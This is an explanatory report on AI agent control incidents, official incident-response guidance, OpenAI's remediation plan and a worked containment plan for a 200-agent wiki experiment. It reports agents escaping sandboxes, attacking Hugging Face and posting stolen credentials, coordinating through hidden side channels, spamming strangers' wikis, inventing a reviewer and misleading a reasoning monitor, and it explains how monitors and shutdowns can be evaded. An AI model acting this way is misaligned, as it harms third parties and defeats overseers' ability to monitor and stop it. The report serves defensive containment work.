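In announcing the May guidance, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) advised organisations not to give agents broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It also advised them to use several layers of defence, manage agents' identities strictly, monitor agents continuously, and work out beforehand what could go wrong. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agencies also want human oversight and explicit accountability.

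The most useful advice for an experimenter may be to deploy agents in stages. A hospital might let an agent draft appointment letters for a month before letting it send any. The researcher with the twenty agents could start with two, read everything they write, and add the others a few at a time. OpenAI instead restarted its evaluations with at least tens of thousands of agents on 7 July, a day after rebuilding the server. The guidance was two months old by then, though the agencies had not written it for tests.

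The guidance is less helpful on third parties because CISA's recommendations mostly protect the organisation that runs the agents. A general ban on contacting outsiders would make no sense for companies, which often want their agents to order paper or answer customers. An experimenter seldom needs her agents to contact anyone, so she can adopt a stricter rule with little inconvenience.

### Whom the October practices cover

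NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA grouped their ten practices under preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that they call the systems "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order tells US agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". An "SI agent" is therefore not necessarily more intelligent than a person.

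The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The Vanguard USA quotes CISA as singling out unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards", which fits the tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI well. University researchers who use publicly available models are probably outside the main audience but can still follow the practices.

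According to National Law Review, an agent can cause a control incident by breaching an implicit limit as well as an explicit one. For example, AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, but when one of them invented a reviewer, that could still count as a breach. The agencies' examples include contacting outsiders or making payments without authorisation, and operating physical equipment in unauthorised ways.

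The action must also be "significant", which leaves much to the operator's judgement. Most people would accept that 13,000 edits to a stranger's wiki in a week are significant. They might disagree about a single list of links, though the agents' use of DseWiki began with one. The agencies have another category for such cases, the near-miss, an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one. Staff who find one odd file can use it to record the file and tell others without having to argue that serious harm has occurred.

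### Testing the controls before a run

The agencies tell operators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Operators should therefore have both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. Irregular's supposedly offline machines would have failed such a test immediately.

Testing a sandbox with an agent can cause an incident, because an agent that succeeds has escaped. The agencies recommend such tests only where out-of-scope actions "could not result in harm to critical systems". That condition protects power stations and hospitals, but not someone's personal wiki. A researcher would do better to start with an ordinary program that tries to contact a server she owns, which can reveal a fault without affecting anyone else.

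Before a run starts, the organisation should carry out a structured risk assessment, and its senior leaders should be satisfied with the result. One assessment can cover several runs, but AISI found that it needs renewing when a stronger model becomes available.

Senior approval also depends on what leaders know. OpenAI approved the restart in July, but the leaders handling the incident did not know about the agents' message board. Staff who prepare an assessment should therefore list every unexpected event from earlier runs, including those that seemed harmless.

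### Monitoring, stopping and keeping evidence

The agencies ask operators to monitor the model's reasoning and outputs, the software that runs it, the machine and the network. If one of these sources is misleading, as a model's reasoning was for one of Anthropic's monitors, staff may still find the problem in another. The agencies also suggest "canaries", decoys such as a fake password that no agent has a good reason to touch. If an agent uses one, staff know it has gone somewhere it should not.

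In TechRadar, an executive at the security firm Mitiga objects that the list of things to monitor leaves out identity, meaning the accounts, keys and permissions an agent uses to act. His job gives him an interest in the subject, but many of OpenAI's runs shared a login, which supports his point.

When something goes wrong, operators should shut down the affected runs automatically and pause similar agents. The Vanguard USA reports that they should also have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or an agent tampers with it. If the researcher's logging program crashes overnight, all twenty agents should stop until she has repaired it. Stopping loses her a night's results, but a developer in the middle of a long training run would lose much more and will be tempted to continue unmonitored for an hour or two.

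The agencies want operators to keep the model itself, logs that agents cannot alter, and records of any actions that the controls rejected. The rejected actions show what an agent tried to do before it found something that worked. A complete transcript may include other people's data, such as a customer list that an agent copied from a company, so the operator has to restrict who can read it.

Investigators should check key facts themselves and use models from a different family than the one under investigation. The outside investigators at OpenAI did not use a different model family; they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts of an attack it had taken part in.

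### What has to happen before a restart

Before agents run again after an incident, the agencies want operators to rebuild from clean copies, check that the monitors and shutdown methods work, and record who accepted the remaining risk. Operators should also show that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agents' actions.

A replay is a good test of a repair but would not have been enough in July. OpenAI's agents left messages on the rebuilt server by a different method, so a replay of their June activity might have falsely reassured everyone. Operators therefore also need to run a small trial with new agents.

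If an incident happens during training, the agencies ask for "training-safe recovery", meaning that staff should avoid restarting in a way that reinforces the bad behaviour or makes later misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, if trainers penalise a model whenever it writes in its reasoning that it intends to get around a restriction, the model may learn to leave this out and get around the restriction anyway. That would make monitors that read its reasoning much less useful.

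### OpenAI's plan of action

OpenAI concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop, so its August plan covers model training as well as security, monitoring and incident response.

The security measures in OpenAI's plan are network and access protections across its research systems, confined execution with several layers of defence, and regular automated security tests. OpenAI is also restricting internet access and tightening control over its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It wants its controls to be independent of one another, which they were not in July, when thousands of separate sandboxes relied on one package server to keep agents off the internet.

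OpenAI previously monitored mainly the reasoning of models that its staff used for coding. It now aims to monitor every workload in which a model has tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm.

If both steps take the full time, agents could continue for an hour. On 11 July, agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face and posted its credentials on their message board only 26 minutes later. OpenAI is therefore right to be working on a system that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page. It is also building tools to find and halt every evaluation of a given type across the company. With such tools, staff might have halted another version of the model before 29 July, when they discovered it was still running.

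OpenAI's new response protocol will specify which behaviour staff must escalate. The examples in the plan are:

- attempts to get around a boundary;
- unauthorised coordination between agents or runs;
- getting around a third party's security controls.

These examples would have covered the notes on the package server in May and the messages on DseWiki, where agents were posting without permission and using one another's answers. They wouldn't cover an agent that has permission to post online and uses an open wiki as its private notebook, because it hasn't broken through any barrier or coordinated with anyone. The wiki's moderator would still have to delete the pages. OpenAI could add "leaving unwanted content on a third party's site" to the list.

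The protocol will also specify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. OpenAI has so far listed these decisions without saying who will make each one. That is understandable in a public document, as long as the on-call staff have a version with names and telephone numbers.

In training, OpenAI plans to discourage behaviour that harms outsiders and to make agents harder to manipulate through unverified channels. The agent that went ahead at Hugging Face because another agent posted "GO" shows why this is needed. OpenAI also plans to discourage misbehaviour more widely by using reward models, which score a model's behaviour. But if those scores depend on what a model writes in its reasoning, they could weaken the monitors that the rest of the plan relies on.

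### Changes at AISI and Irregular

AISI restricted internet access and planned better monitoring after its own incident. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, it had also acknowledged by 1 October that nobody should assume any one layer of protection is enough.

SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular has described work on sharing forensic evidence with its customers and rechecking its test environments. The column recommends going further by giving customers a contractual right to ask, months later, whether their tests ran on a faulty configuration. To answer, the evaluator would need to have recorded which version of the environment each run used, how it was set up and who approved it.

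This is practical and would have helped Anthropic, which in July found break-ins dating back to April. The record might be a few lines per run. Participants in NIST's May workshop also saw a need for stronger contract terms on notifying customers of incidents and on vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov.

### The rules compared

The table compares OpenAI's plan with the named summaries of the two sets of government guidance. "Silent" means the summary or plan gives no answer.

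| | October practices (National Law Review, The Vanguard USA) | May guidance (CISA, Edwards) | August plan (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must authorise a run? | Senior leadership, after a risk assessment | Silent | Protocol will settle who approves a restart; silent on first starts |
| Must someone test the isolation? | Yes, before use and before a restart | Regular security assessments; silent on isolation | Regular automated security tests |
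| May agents write to third parties? | Silent on a ban; unauthorised contact can be a control incident | Silent | Silent on a ban; getting around a third party's security leads to escalation |
| Who can stop a run? | Automatic shutdown; silent on who else | Human oversight; silent on who | Staff who receive a severe alert; automatic stop in development |
| Who must be told? | Affected parties; government as the law requires, otherwise voluntarily; the public where appropriate | Silent | Internal teams; affected parties "where appropriate" |

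The answers on third parties are the weakest. An allowlist limits which sites agents can reach, but a site on the list may accept uploads. A public package registry does, for example, and Mythos 5 used one to publish malware. Monitoring may catch such an upload only after somebody has installed the package.

An operator who adopts the October practices could add one sentence: "Agents may not change anything on a system unless its owner has agreed." Unlike a total ban, this rule would allow tests that need a live service whose owner has agreed to them.

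The October practices are stronger on notices. The agencies ask developers to notify everyone whose systems agents compromised or exploited, even if those systems were not the final target. This would include the customer of Modal whose program OpenAI's agents took over on their way to Hugging Face. It may not include the owner of an open wiki, since the agents there mostly used an "edit" button that worked for everybody. OpenAI's own criteria for notices are broader here and have covered such "agent spam" since September.

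Owners also need notices because there are things only they can do. Mitiga's executive points out that the agencies tell a developer to revoke only the credentials it controls. This is the right limit, since the developer has no authority over anyone else's accounts, but it means a stolen password keeps working until the developer tells the owner.

A late notice may also arrive after the owner has deleted the evidence. The same article gives 90 days as a typical period for keeping logs. It reports that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, and that a false tip from an Anthropic model to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. If Google told the companies only after confirming the breach, they may have had little evidence left to examine.

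### What is binding

The October practices are voluntary, and the agencies say they are not legal guidance. The May guidance is also only advice. OpenAI's plan is a public promise that OpenAI can change.

Existing law is binding but poorly suited to control incidents. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent, but nobody directs the agent's actions in such an incident, so prosecutors might struggle to prove that anyone at the company meant it to happen. Developers must still comply with any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to the authorities.

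An affected company could also sue a developer for carelessness. The lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the voluntary October practices to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably. If so, a developer that never tested its sandbox would have to explain to a judge why it ignored published advice. This is a prediction from lawyers who advise companies on such risks for a living, but courts do often look at what an industry's own guidance recommends.

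A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, but it would not cover universities or small nonprofits. NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response and may add a separate part on malfunctions and other unintended actions that cause harm, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Do developers judge themselves?

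Critics can fairly object that the people who want a run to go ahead also decide whether it is safe. Under the October practices, the developer's leaders have to be satisfied with the risk. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety leaders assesses the safeguards and advises the company's leadership. OpenAI says a committee of its foundation's board provides independent oversight, but the committee is part of the same organisation.

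Other industries seem to face more outside pressure. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that many people in cybersecurity would see Anthropic's mistake as "sloppy", and that an ordinary security company could face lawsuits and possibly regulators for something similar. Nobody outside Anthropic could have made it look for its break-ins. In *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, Gallagher, Manson and Robertson also quote Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, who observed that Anthropic found the break-ins because it started looking.

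Developers can reply that they allow outside scrutiny. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give NIST's AI centre access to unreleased models. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that the centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the July attack and publish their findings, and it hired the security company CrowdStrike to check OpenAI's own findings.

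Most of these real concessions address a different problem. A government test showing that a model is good at hacking doesn't reveal whether the developer's sandboxes share a password. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Gold that the centre also has fewer staff and less computing power than the companies, though she thought the agreements could help with that. METR and Redwood did investigate what happened inside OpenAI's systems, but only after the attack.

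Outside evaluators can make the same mistakes as developers. Agents reached real organisations and people during tests by Irregular and AISI, both outside evaluators. Evaluators who check developers' containment therefore also need independent checks on their own containment.

The October practices call for independent auditors to examine a developer's controls, monitoring and methods of detecting incidents. This is the right kind of inspection, but for now a developer can decline it. A developer that accepts can choose its own auditor and perhaps keep the findings private. Requiring the auditor to publish a short summary would remove some of the doubt this creates.

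Eurasia Review's column raises the opposite worry, that independent evaluation and protected logs cost so much that only the largest laboratories could comply. This would be a serious problem if every experiment needed a professional audit, but a colleague can check some of them. The researcher with the twenty agents can ask someone from another department to try to connect to outside systems from inside her sandbox, and agree not to start the experiment until those attempts fail.

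## A worked plan for an experiment with a shared wiki

This plan describes a hypothetical experiment. The researcher who gave twenty agents a wiki wants to know whether agents leave each other notes when nobody suggests it. This time she uses 200 agents and gives each one 30 questions about figures such as wages or school places, a collection of saved web pages that contain the answers, and access to a wiki. She tells the agents that they may edit the wiki, but not what to put there. Many of the questions go to several agents, so a note from one could save another work. After three hours she counts the notes and checks which agents used them.

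Some questions need calculations, so each agent has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a larger one. The researcher provided the wiki for the agents to share, so notes there are part of her data and not a reason to stop the run. Notes anywhere else would be a side channel.

### Every system and its owner

Before she installs anything, the researcher lists each system that the experiment uses, who owns it, and where she has the permission in writing.

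| System | Owner | Written permission | What agents may do there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers that run the agents' machines | Her department | Email from the head of computing | Run programs on their own machines |
| Laboratory network | The university's network team | Email that names the dates and the worst cases | Reach the wiki and the saved pages |
| Wiki | The researcher | Her own plan | Read and edit |
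| Saved web pages | The researcher owns the server, the sites' authors own the text | The sites' terms or licences | Read |
| Model | The company that sells access to it | The company's terms, and an email if they are unclear | Nothing directly |
| Listening server, for testing the isolation | A cloud provider, which rents it to her | The provider's terms | Nothing |
| Storage for logs | Her department | Same email as for the servers | Nothing |

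Writing a list like this often reveals an owner nobody had thought of. If the department's servers copy their files to a backup company every night, the agents' files go there too. The researcher then has to either ask the department to pause the backup or add the company to her list.

Saul (2026), who manages a team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with security incidents, advises organisations to catalogue their API keys and service accounts before anything goes wrong. The researcher lists 200 wiki accounts, one key for the model and a few administrator passwords, and notes how to revoke each one.

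She gives each agent a single account, created for this run, that works only on the wiki. The wiki puts the account's name on every edit, so an agent can't sign as an administrator, as some agents did on DseWiki. Separate accounts also let her cut off one agent without disturbing the other 199. A manager at the security company DigiCert gives businesses similar advice in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*.

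The saved pages may contain real credentials that strangers exposed by accident. For example, OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. The researcher therefore searches her copies for passwords and keys and deletes any she finds before any agent can read the pages.

### Instructions without false statements

The first practice in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) includes telling agents the scope of their task and any restrictions. The researcher's instructions might read:

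> You have 30 questions. The answers are in the saved pages. You may read those pages, run programs on your own machine, and read and edit the wiki. Do not use or try to reach any other system. Your machine has no internet connection. If you can't find an answer, write "not found" and go on. You lose a point for a wrong answer but not for "not found".

Each of these statements has to be true. She asks a student to find all the answers in the saved pages, because the trouble on OpenAI's package server began with a task that no agent could complete. She also has to test the statement about the internet connection instead of assuming it is true.

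Clear instructions probably prevent some misbehaviour. AISI gave its agents no explicit limits on how to use the internet, and OpenAI notes that AISI considers this a possible cause of what followed. But an agent can ignore instructions, so the rest of the plan has to work even if one does.

### Blocking connections where agents cannot change the block

A firewall controls which network connections can pass. The researcher puts hers on a separate machine between the agents and the rest of the network. It blocks every connection except those to the wiki and the server with the saved pages. No agent has an account on the firewall or can open its settings. If she had instead used a setting on each agent's own machine to block connections, an agent that gained control of its machine could change the setting.

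OpenAI now uses two separate layers for risky workloads, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding network, so that a single fault does not let a workload escape. The researcher can imitate this by also switching off outside connections on the servers that run the virtual machines.

Some gaps are easy to overlook:

- The internet uses an older and a newer kind of address, and a firewall rule written for one may not cover the other.
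- Name lookups are outbound connections too, so the agents get a small local directory that contains only the names used in the experiment.
- Software that wants to download updates will keep trying. She installs everything beforehand and turns updates off.
- The wiki may be able to fetch pictures, preview links or send email. She disables these functions and blocks the wiki server's own outbound connections.

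### A model behind a company's API

If the model runs on the researcher's own hardware, nothing in the experiment needs the internet. But she will probably rent access to a company's model through an API, which lets a program send text to the model over the internet and receive its replies. In that case, the controlling program, which runs on a separate machine outside the sandbox, should be the part that goes online.

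The controlling program sends the model an agent's task and a record of what the agent has done so far. The model replies with the next action, such as opening a saved page. The controlling program passes the action to the agent's machine, which carries it out and returns the result. The controlling program then adds the result to the record and sends the updated record to the model. The agent's machine never contacts the company. The API key stays with the controlling program, whose machine may connect only to the company's address.

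This arrangement has two weak points. Some companies let their models search the web or run code on the company's servers while preparing a reply. Neither activity passes through the researcher's firewall, so she has to turn both off in her API requests and check that they are off. The controlling program must also never carry out an agent's action on its own machine, which has a live connection and holds the key.

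### Names and addresses that belong to nobody

The researcher includes some questions about invented organisations, such as a bus company with a made-up timetable, because no model can know the answers from its training. These organisations need web addresses, and an address that sounds invented may belong to somebody, as Irregular discovered with its fictional company.

*Reserved Top Level DNS Names* (Eastlake and Panitz, 1999) reserves four domain endings for purposes like this: ".test", ".example", ".invalid" and ".localhost". It also reserves "example.com", "example.net" and "example.org", and warns that test software can end up running against the real internet. If the software contains only reserved names, it has no stranger's site to contact by mistake.

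The reserved names are not interchangeable. Cheshire and Krochmal (2013), in *Special-Use Domain Names*, specify how software should treat each one:

- Names ending in ".test" work on private networks if the administrator sets them up, and nobody can register one for a public site. The wiki and the bus company's pages can use these.
- Names ending in ".invalid" should produce an error on every network. The researcher uses them for anything that agents should not be able to open.
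- Software looks up "example.org" and its siblings in the ordinary way, and a real website exists there. They are fine in a manual but a poor choice for an agent's target.

The saved pages also contain thousands of links to real sites. The researcher runs a program that points each link to her saved copy of the linked page, or to a name ending in ".invalid" if she has no copy. An agent that knows a site's real name can still type it, so she still needs the firewall.

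Numerical addresses need the same care. *IPv4 Address Blocks Reserved for Documentation* (Arkko, Cotton and Vegoda, 2010) lists three blocks for use in examples: addresses beginning with 192.0.2, 198.51.100 and 203.0.113. Each block has 256 addresses, which gives the researcher 768 for the servers of her invented organisations. These addresses should not appear on the public internet, and the document recommends that network operators filter them out.

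According to the same document, the three blocks are not for local use, so the experiment's real machines need other addresses. *Special Use IPv4 Addresses* (Cotton and Vegoda, 2010) lists the private ranges, which include every address beginning with 10 or 192.168. Any organisation may use these on its own network, and most do, so the address the researcher picks for her wiki may already belong to another device on campus, such as a printer. She asks the network team for an unused range. The firewall has to block the rest of the campus as well as the internet.

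### Checking the isolation from inside

Somebody has to test the connection itself, because the people who set up a test can disagree about its connections even afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet access in Irregular's environment to a misconfiguration. According to a source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the access was there to make the tests realistic, but the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures.

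The researcher rents a small server from a cloud provider and sets it up to record every attempt to contact it. She then writes a short test program and installs it on a machine that is identical to the agents' machines and sits on the same network, but has no agent. The check has four steps:

1. She runs the program on an ordinary office computer. The listening server should record the contact. If it doesn't, the server is broken, and a broken server would make any firewall look perfect.
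2. She runs the program inside the sandbox. It tries to reach the listening server by name and by number, with both kinds of address, and by asking the wiki to fetch a picture from it. Nothing should arrive.
3. She opens the firewall for the listening server alone, confirms that the contact now arrives, closes the firewall and repeats the second step. This shows that the firewall stopped the program, and not an unplugged cable.
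4. During the run, the program repeats its attempts every minute. If one arrives, the whole experiment stops automatically.

The fourth step is necessary because an isolated network can become connected during a run. A technician may change a setting, or an agent may find a flaw.

The test program tries only one destination, and only by the routes the researcher thought of, so it would miss a forgotten firewall exception for a software company's update site. She also reads the firewall's record of accepted connections, which should list only the wiki and the saved pages. It also helps if a colleague from another department looks for a way out, because he won't share her assumptions about how the network works.

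### What a clean pilot proves

The researcher starts with two agents, then runs 20, and only then all 200. The smaller runs are a good way to find broken settings and questions with no answer. But if all 20 agents behave well, she has learned little about how often agents misbehave.

Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or 8.2%. Those agents were practising attacks with an open connection, so the figure does not predict what agents on a closed wiki will do. But if each of the researcher's 20 agents misbehaved at that rate, her pilot would still have about an 18% chance (0.918²⁰) of showing no misbehaviour. She would need 36 agents to bring that chance below 5%.

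A pilot is more likely to miss rarer problems. If each agent has a 1% chance of misbehaving, a pilot of 20 agents has about an 82% chance of showing no misbehavior. In the full run of 200 agents, the chance that at least one misbehaves is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Multiplying the two gives a 71% chance of a clean pilot followed by at least one incident in the full run, which is by far the most likely outcome.

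These calculations treat agents as independent, but agents that share a wiki can influence one another. One note can change what all its readers do, and a pilot with 20 agents produces fewer notes than a full run with 200. The researcher therefore keeps every control in place even if the pilot turns up no problems.

She can also use the pilot to test the alarms. Her test program does something forbidden, such as logging in with a decoy password, and she measures how long the alert takes to reach someone. If no alert arrives, she would have missed a real agent that did the same.

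### When to stop, and who decides

The researcher writes down the stop conditions before the run, while nobody has results to lose. Some of them stop everything automatically:

- the listening server records a contact from inside the sandbox;
- the firewall accepts a connection to anything except the wiki and the saved pages;
- an agent uses a decoy password;
- the test program, a log or a monitor stops working.

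Others require judgement, so a person stops the run first and then reads what happened:

- an agent keeps trying to connect after the firewall has refused it;
- agents leave messages for each other anywhere except the wiki;
- a note explains how to get around a restriction;
- an agent uses another agent's account or poses as the researcher;
- somebody outside the experiment reports something odd;
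- the person on duty can't explain what the agents are doing.

The researcher hopes to find notes like one identifying the saved page with the wage figures. If she finds a note explaining how to reach the internet, she ends the run, even if nobody has followed it yet. She may regret losing the rest of the data, since other agents' reactions to such a note would be interesting. She can study those reactions later by planting a similar note, with an invented route that leads nowhere, in a wiki with fewer agents.

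A single refused connection usually comes from a program checking for updates. The researcher finds and removes these programs during the pilot. Otherwise the person on duty sees hundreds of harmless refusals and soon stops reading them.

That person should be a named colleague, preferably not the researcher, because she wants to finish her paper. Under the plan, he may stop the run at any time, for any reason, without asking anyone. If he stops it unnecessarily, the experiment loses at most three hours of work. OpenAI's on-call staff advised on 27 June that a run could continue, and a written rule like this would have made it easier for any one of them to disagree.

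Restarting is deliberately harder than stopping. He and the head of computing must both read what caused the stop and then agree in writing. During the run, he also presses a button every ten minutes to confirm that he is watching. If he falls asleep or his connection fails, the run pauses.

### How much a delay costs

At six actions a minute each, 200 agents take 1,200 actions a minute, so they take 600 more if the run stops 30 seconds after an alert. If the person on duty first has to find the researcher, who is teaching, and discuss the alert with her, 15 minutes can easily pass. By then the agents have taken 18,000 actions, about as many as the posts agents left on DseWiki and five other wikis in more than seven weeks.

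Most of the 18,000 actions would be harmless, such as opening a saved page. If one action in a thousand changed something on a stranger's system, the quick stop would allow 0.6 such changes on average and the slow stop 18, and somebody would have to find and undo each one.

Participants in NIST's workshop warned that failures involving agents may unfold faster than people can respond, as MeriTalk reports. The clearest stop conditions are automatic for this reason. The researcher can also slow the agents down. A limit of two actions a minute would cut the 18,000 to 6,000, but the run would take nine hours instead of three. One person can't watch closely for that long, so it would be better to use fewer agents.

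### Rehearsing the shutdown

A shutdown has to reach everything that could let an agent continue. The researcher's runs in this order:

1. The firewall refuses all connections, including those to the wiki and the saved pages.
2. The job queue stops, and then the controlling program. If the controlling program stopped first, the queue might treat its agents as failed jobs and start replacements.
3. The researcher's script cancels the API key, in case a second copy of the controlling program is running somewhere.
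4. The virtual machines pause and save their state. An agent may have started a program that keeps running without any further instruction from the model.
5. The script disables the wiki accounts, locks the wiki against edits, and copies the wiki and all logs to storage that no agent can reach.
6. The person on duty checks that no machine is running, that the old accounts no longer work, and that the company's usage page shows no new requests.

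One prepared script can carry out the first five steps. The notes on the wiki must be deleted only after the copy is complete and before another group of agents starts.

None of these steps involves asking the agents to stop. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and then checks that they can no longer access anything. The article says the drill must take place while agents are working together, and that telling an agent to stop achieves little if its tools still work. It also says organisations should be sure that an agent will obey the order. That would be useful to know, but an agent that obeys in ten drills may not obey in the eleventh, so the researcher's shutdown should work equally well on an agent that refuses.

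She rehearses it twice, first during the pilot with 20 real agents. For the second rehearsal, she replaces the agents with 200 simple programs that edit the wiki six times a minute, because stopping 200 machines may take much longer than stopping 20. These programs don't use the model, so the rehearsal costs almost nothing.

A colleague chooses when to start the drill and warns no one. The person on duty follows the written instructions without the researcher's help, since she may be unreachable in a real incident. Google's engineers practise similarly, using role-play based on real incidents, which they call the "Wheel of Misfortune", according to O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)*. In one possible scenario for the wiki study, the firewall's log has filled the disk, one agent has just tried the decoy password, and the researcher's phone is off.

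A team member times the rehearsal from the alert to the last recorded action. The team then tries to log in to every cancelled account and opens the saved logs. If an account still works or a log is missing, the rehearsal has failed, even if the agents stopped quickly.

Unfinished work can also cause trouble when a system comes back online. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* describes how agents might blindly repeat an interrupted task and, for instance, place an order twice. After an unplanned stop, the researcher deletes the remaining jobs and starts a new run with fresh machines.

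### A record of each run

A column in SC Media lists what testers should record for every run, and most of it suits the wiki study. For each run, the researcher records on one page the date, the version of the controlling program, the firewall rules in force, the systems the agents were allowed to use, the model and its safeguards, and where she stored the logs. If somebody discovers a year later that a version of the firewall software was faulty, she can see which runs used it.

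She can't recreate the information by repeating the run. AI systems may behave differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce, as ExecutiveGov reports from NIST's workshop. She also keeps all her transcripts in one indexed place. Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed a batch of transcripts, which the company found only while collecting material for METR, according to SecurityWeek.

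### Whom to tell, and when

| When | Whom | What |
|---|---|---|
| A month before | Head of computing, network team | The plan, the worst cases and a request for written permission |
| A month before | Ethics board | A description of the study, so that the board can confirm it involves no people |
| A week before | Everyone who shares the servers, the university's security desk | The dates and two telephone numbers |
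| At the start and end | Network team | A short message that the run has started or finished |
| Straight after an unplanned stop | Head of computing, network team | What happened, and that nothing will restart without their agreement |
| Within a day of good reason to think agents touched an outside system | The owner of that system | A first notice, as described earlier |
| A week after | Everyone who received the plan | That the accounts are closed, and anything unexpected |
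| On publication | Readers of the paper | Every unplanned stop and near-miss |

The university's security desk is easy to forget, but it needs to know about the experiment and have a number to call. If an agent gets out, a stranger who looks up the address behind the traffic will probably complain to the university. NIST, NSA and CISA similarly ask operators to give affected outsiders a way to report incidents.

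Many papers leave out their failed runs. Even a single sentence, such as "we stopped two of nine runs because agents tried to make outbound connections", would help the next researcher estimate her own risk.

### A one-page checklist

Before the run:

- [ ] Every system is on the list, with its owner and written permission.
- [ ] The wiki is private, and the saved pages contain no real passwords or keys.
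- [ ] Agents have only accounts that work on the wiki, one each.
- [ ] Invented names end in ".test" or ".invalid", and invented addresses come from the reserved blocks.
- [ ] The instructions are true, and every question has an answer.
- [ ] The firewall refuses everything except the wiki and the saved pages, and no agent can change it.
- [ ] Only the controlling program can reach the model's API, and the model's own web search is off.
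- [ ] The test program can reach the listening server from outside the sandbox and cannot from inside.
- [ ] The alarms went off when someone set them off on purpose.
- [ ] The person on duty has completed a shutdown without help.
- [ ] The network team and the security desk know the dates.

During the run:

- [ ] The person on duty is watching and may stop everything without asking.
- [ ] The test program tries to connect every minute.
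- [ ] The run stops if a monitor, a log or the person on duty fails to respond.

After the run:

- [ ] The logs and a copy of the wiki are in storage that agents can't reach.
- [ ] All accounts and keys are cancelled, and the machines are gone.
- [ ] The record of the run is complete.
- [ ] Everyone who received the plan has heard how it went.

If any box in the first list is empty, the run does not start.

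### What a lone researcher can afford

Most of this plan takes more time than money. The wiki software and reserved names are free, and a small listening server costs a few pounds a month. Saving and cleaning the pages may take a few days, and a colleague might spend an afternoon trying to escape the sandbox.

She can't read everything the agents do, because 200 agents take 216,000 actions in three hours, and reading them at five seconds each would take her 300 hours. Instead, she can read every refused connection, every note that mentions a restriction, and a random sample of the rest. She will miss some misbehaviour, so she should state in her paper how much she read.

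If she can't meet one of the requirements, she should remove the part of the study that depends on it:

- If she can't set up a firewall that agents are unable to change, she takes away the agents' machines. The controlling program then offers each agent only three functions, which are to read a saved page, read a wiki page and edit a wiki page, and it carries them out on local files. Agents can still leave each other notes, but she can't learn whether they would leave notes anywhere else, and she has to drop the questions that need complicated calculations.
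- If nobody can share the duty, she runs the agents only while she is at her desk and able to watch. Twenty agents for an hour, repeated ten times, give her 200 agents in total, though she won't see how 200 behave together.
- If the network team doesn't answer, she uses a single computer with no network connection and a small model that runs on it. Small models may be worse at using a wiki, so the results may not apply to larger ones.
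- If a question needs this morning's news, she drops the question.
- If the shutdown fails with 200 machines, she reduces the number until it works.

The isolation check is the one requirement she can't replace with a simpler version. If the test program keeps reaching the listening server and she can't find out why, she shouldn't run any agents on those machines. She could instead study the 14,666 published DseWiki edits. They can't show what would have happened with different questions or a different wiki, but they contain thousands of notes that agents left for each other, and reading them puts no further load on anyone's site.
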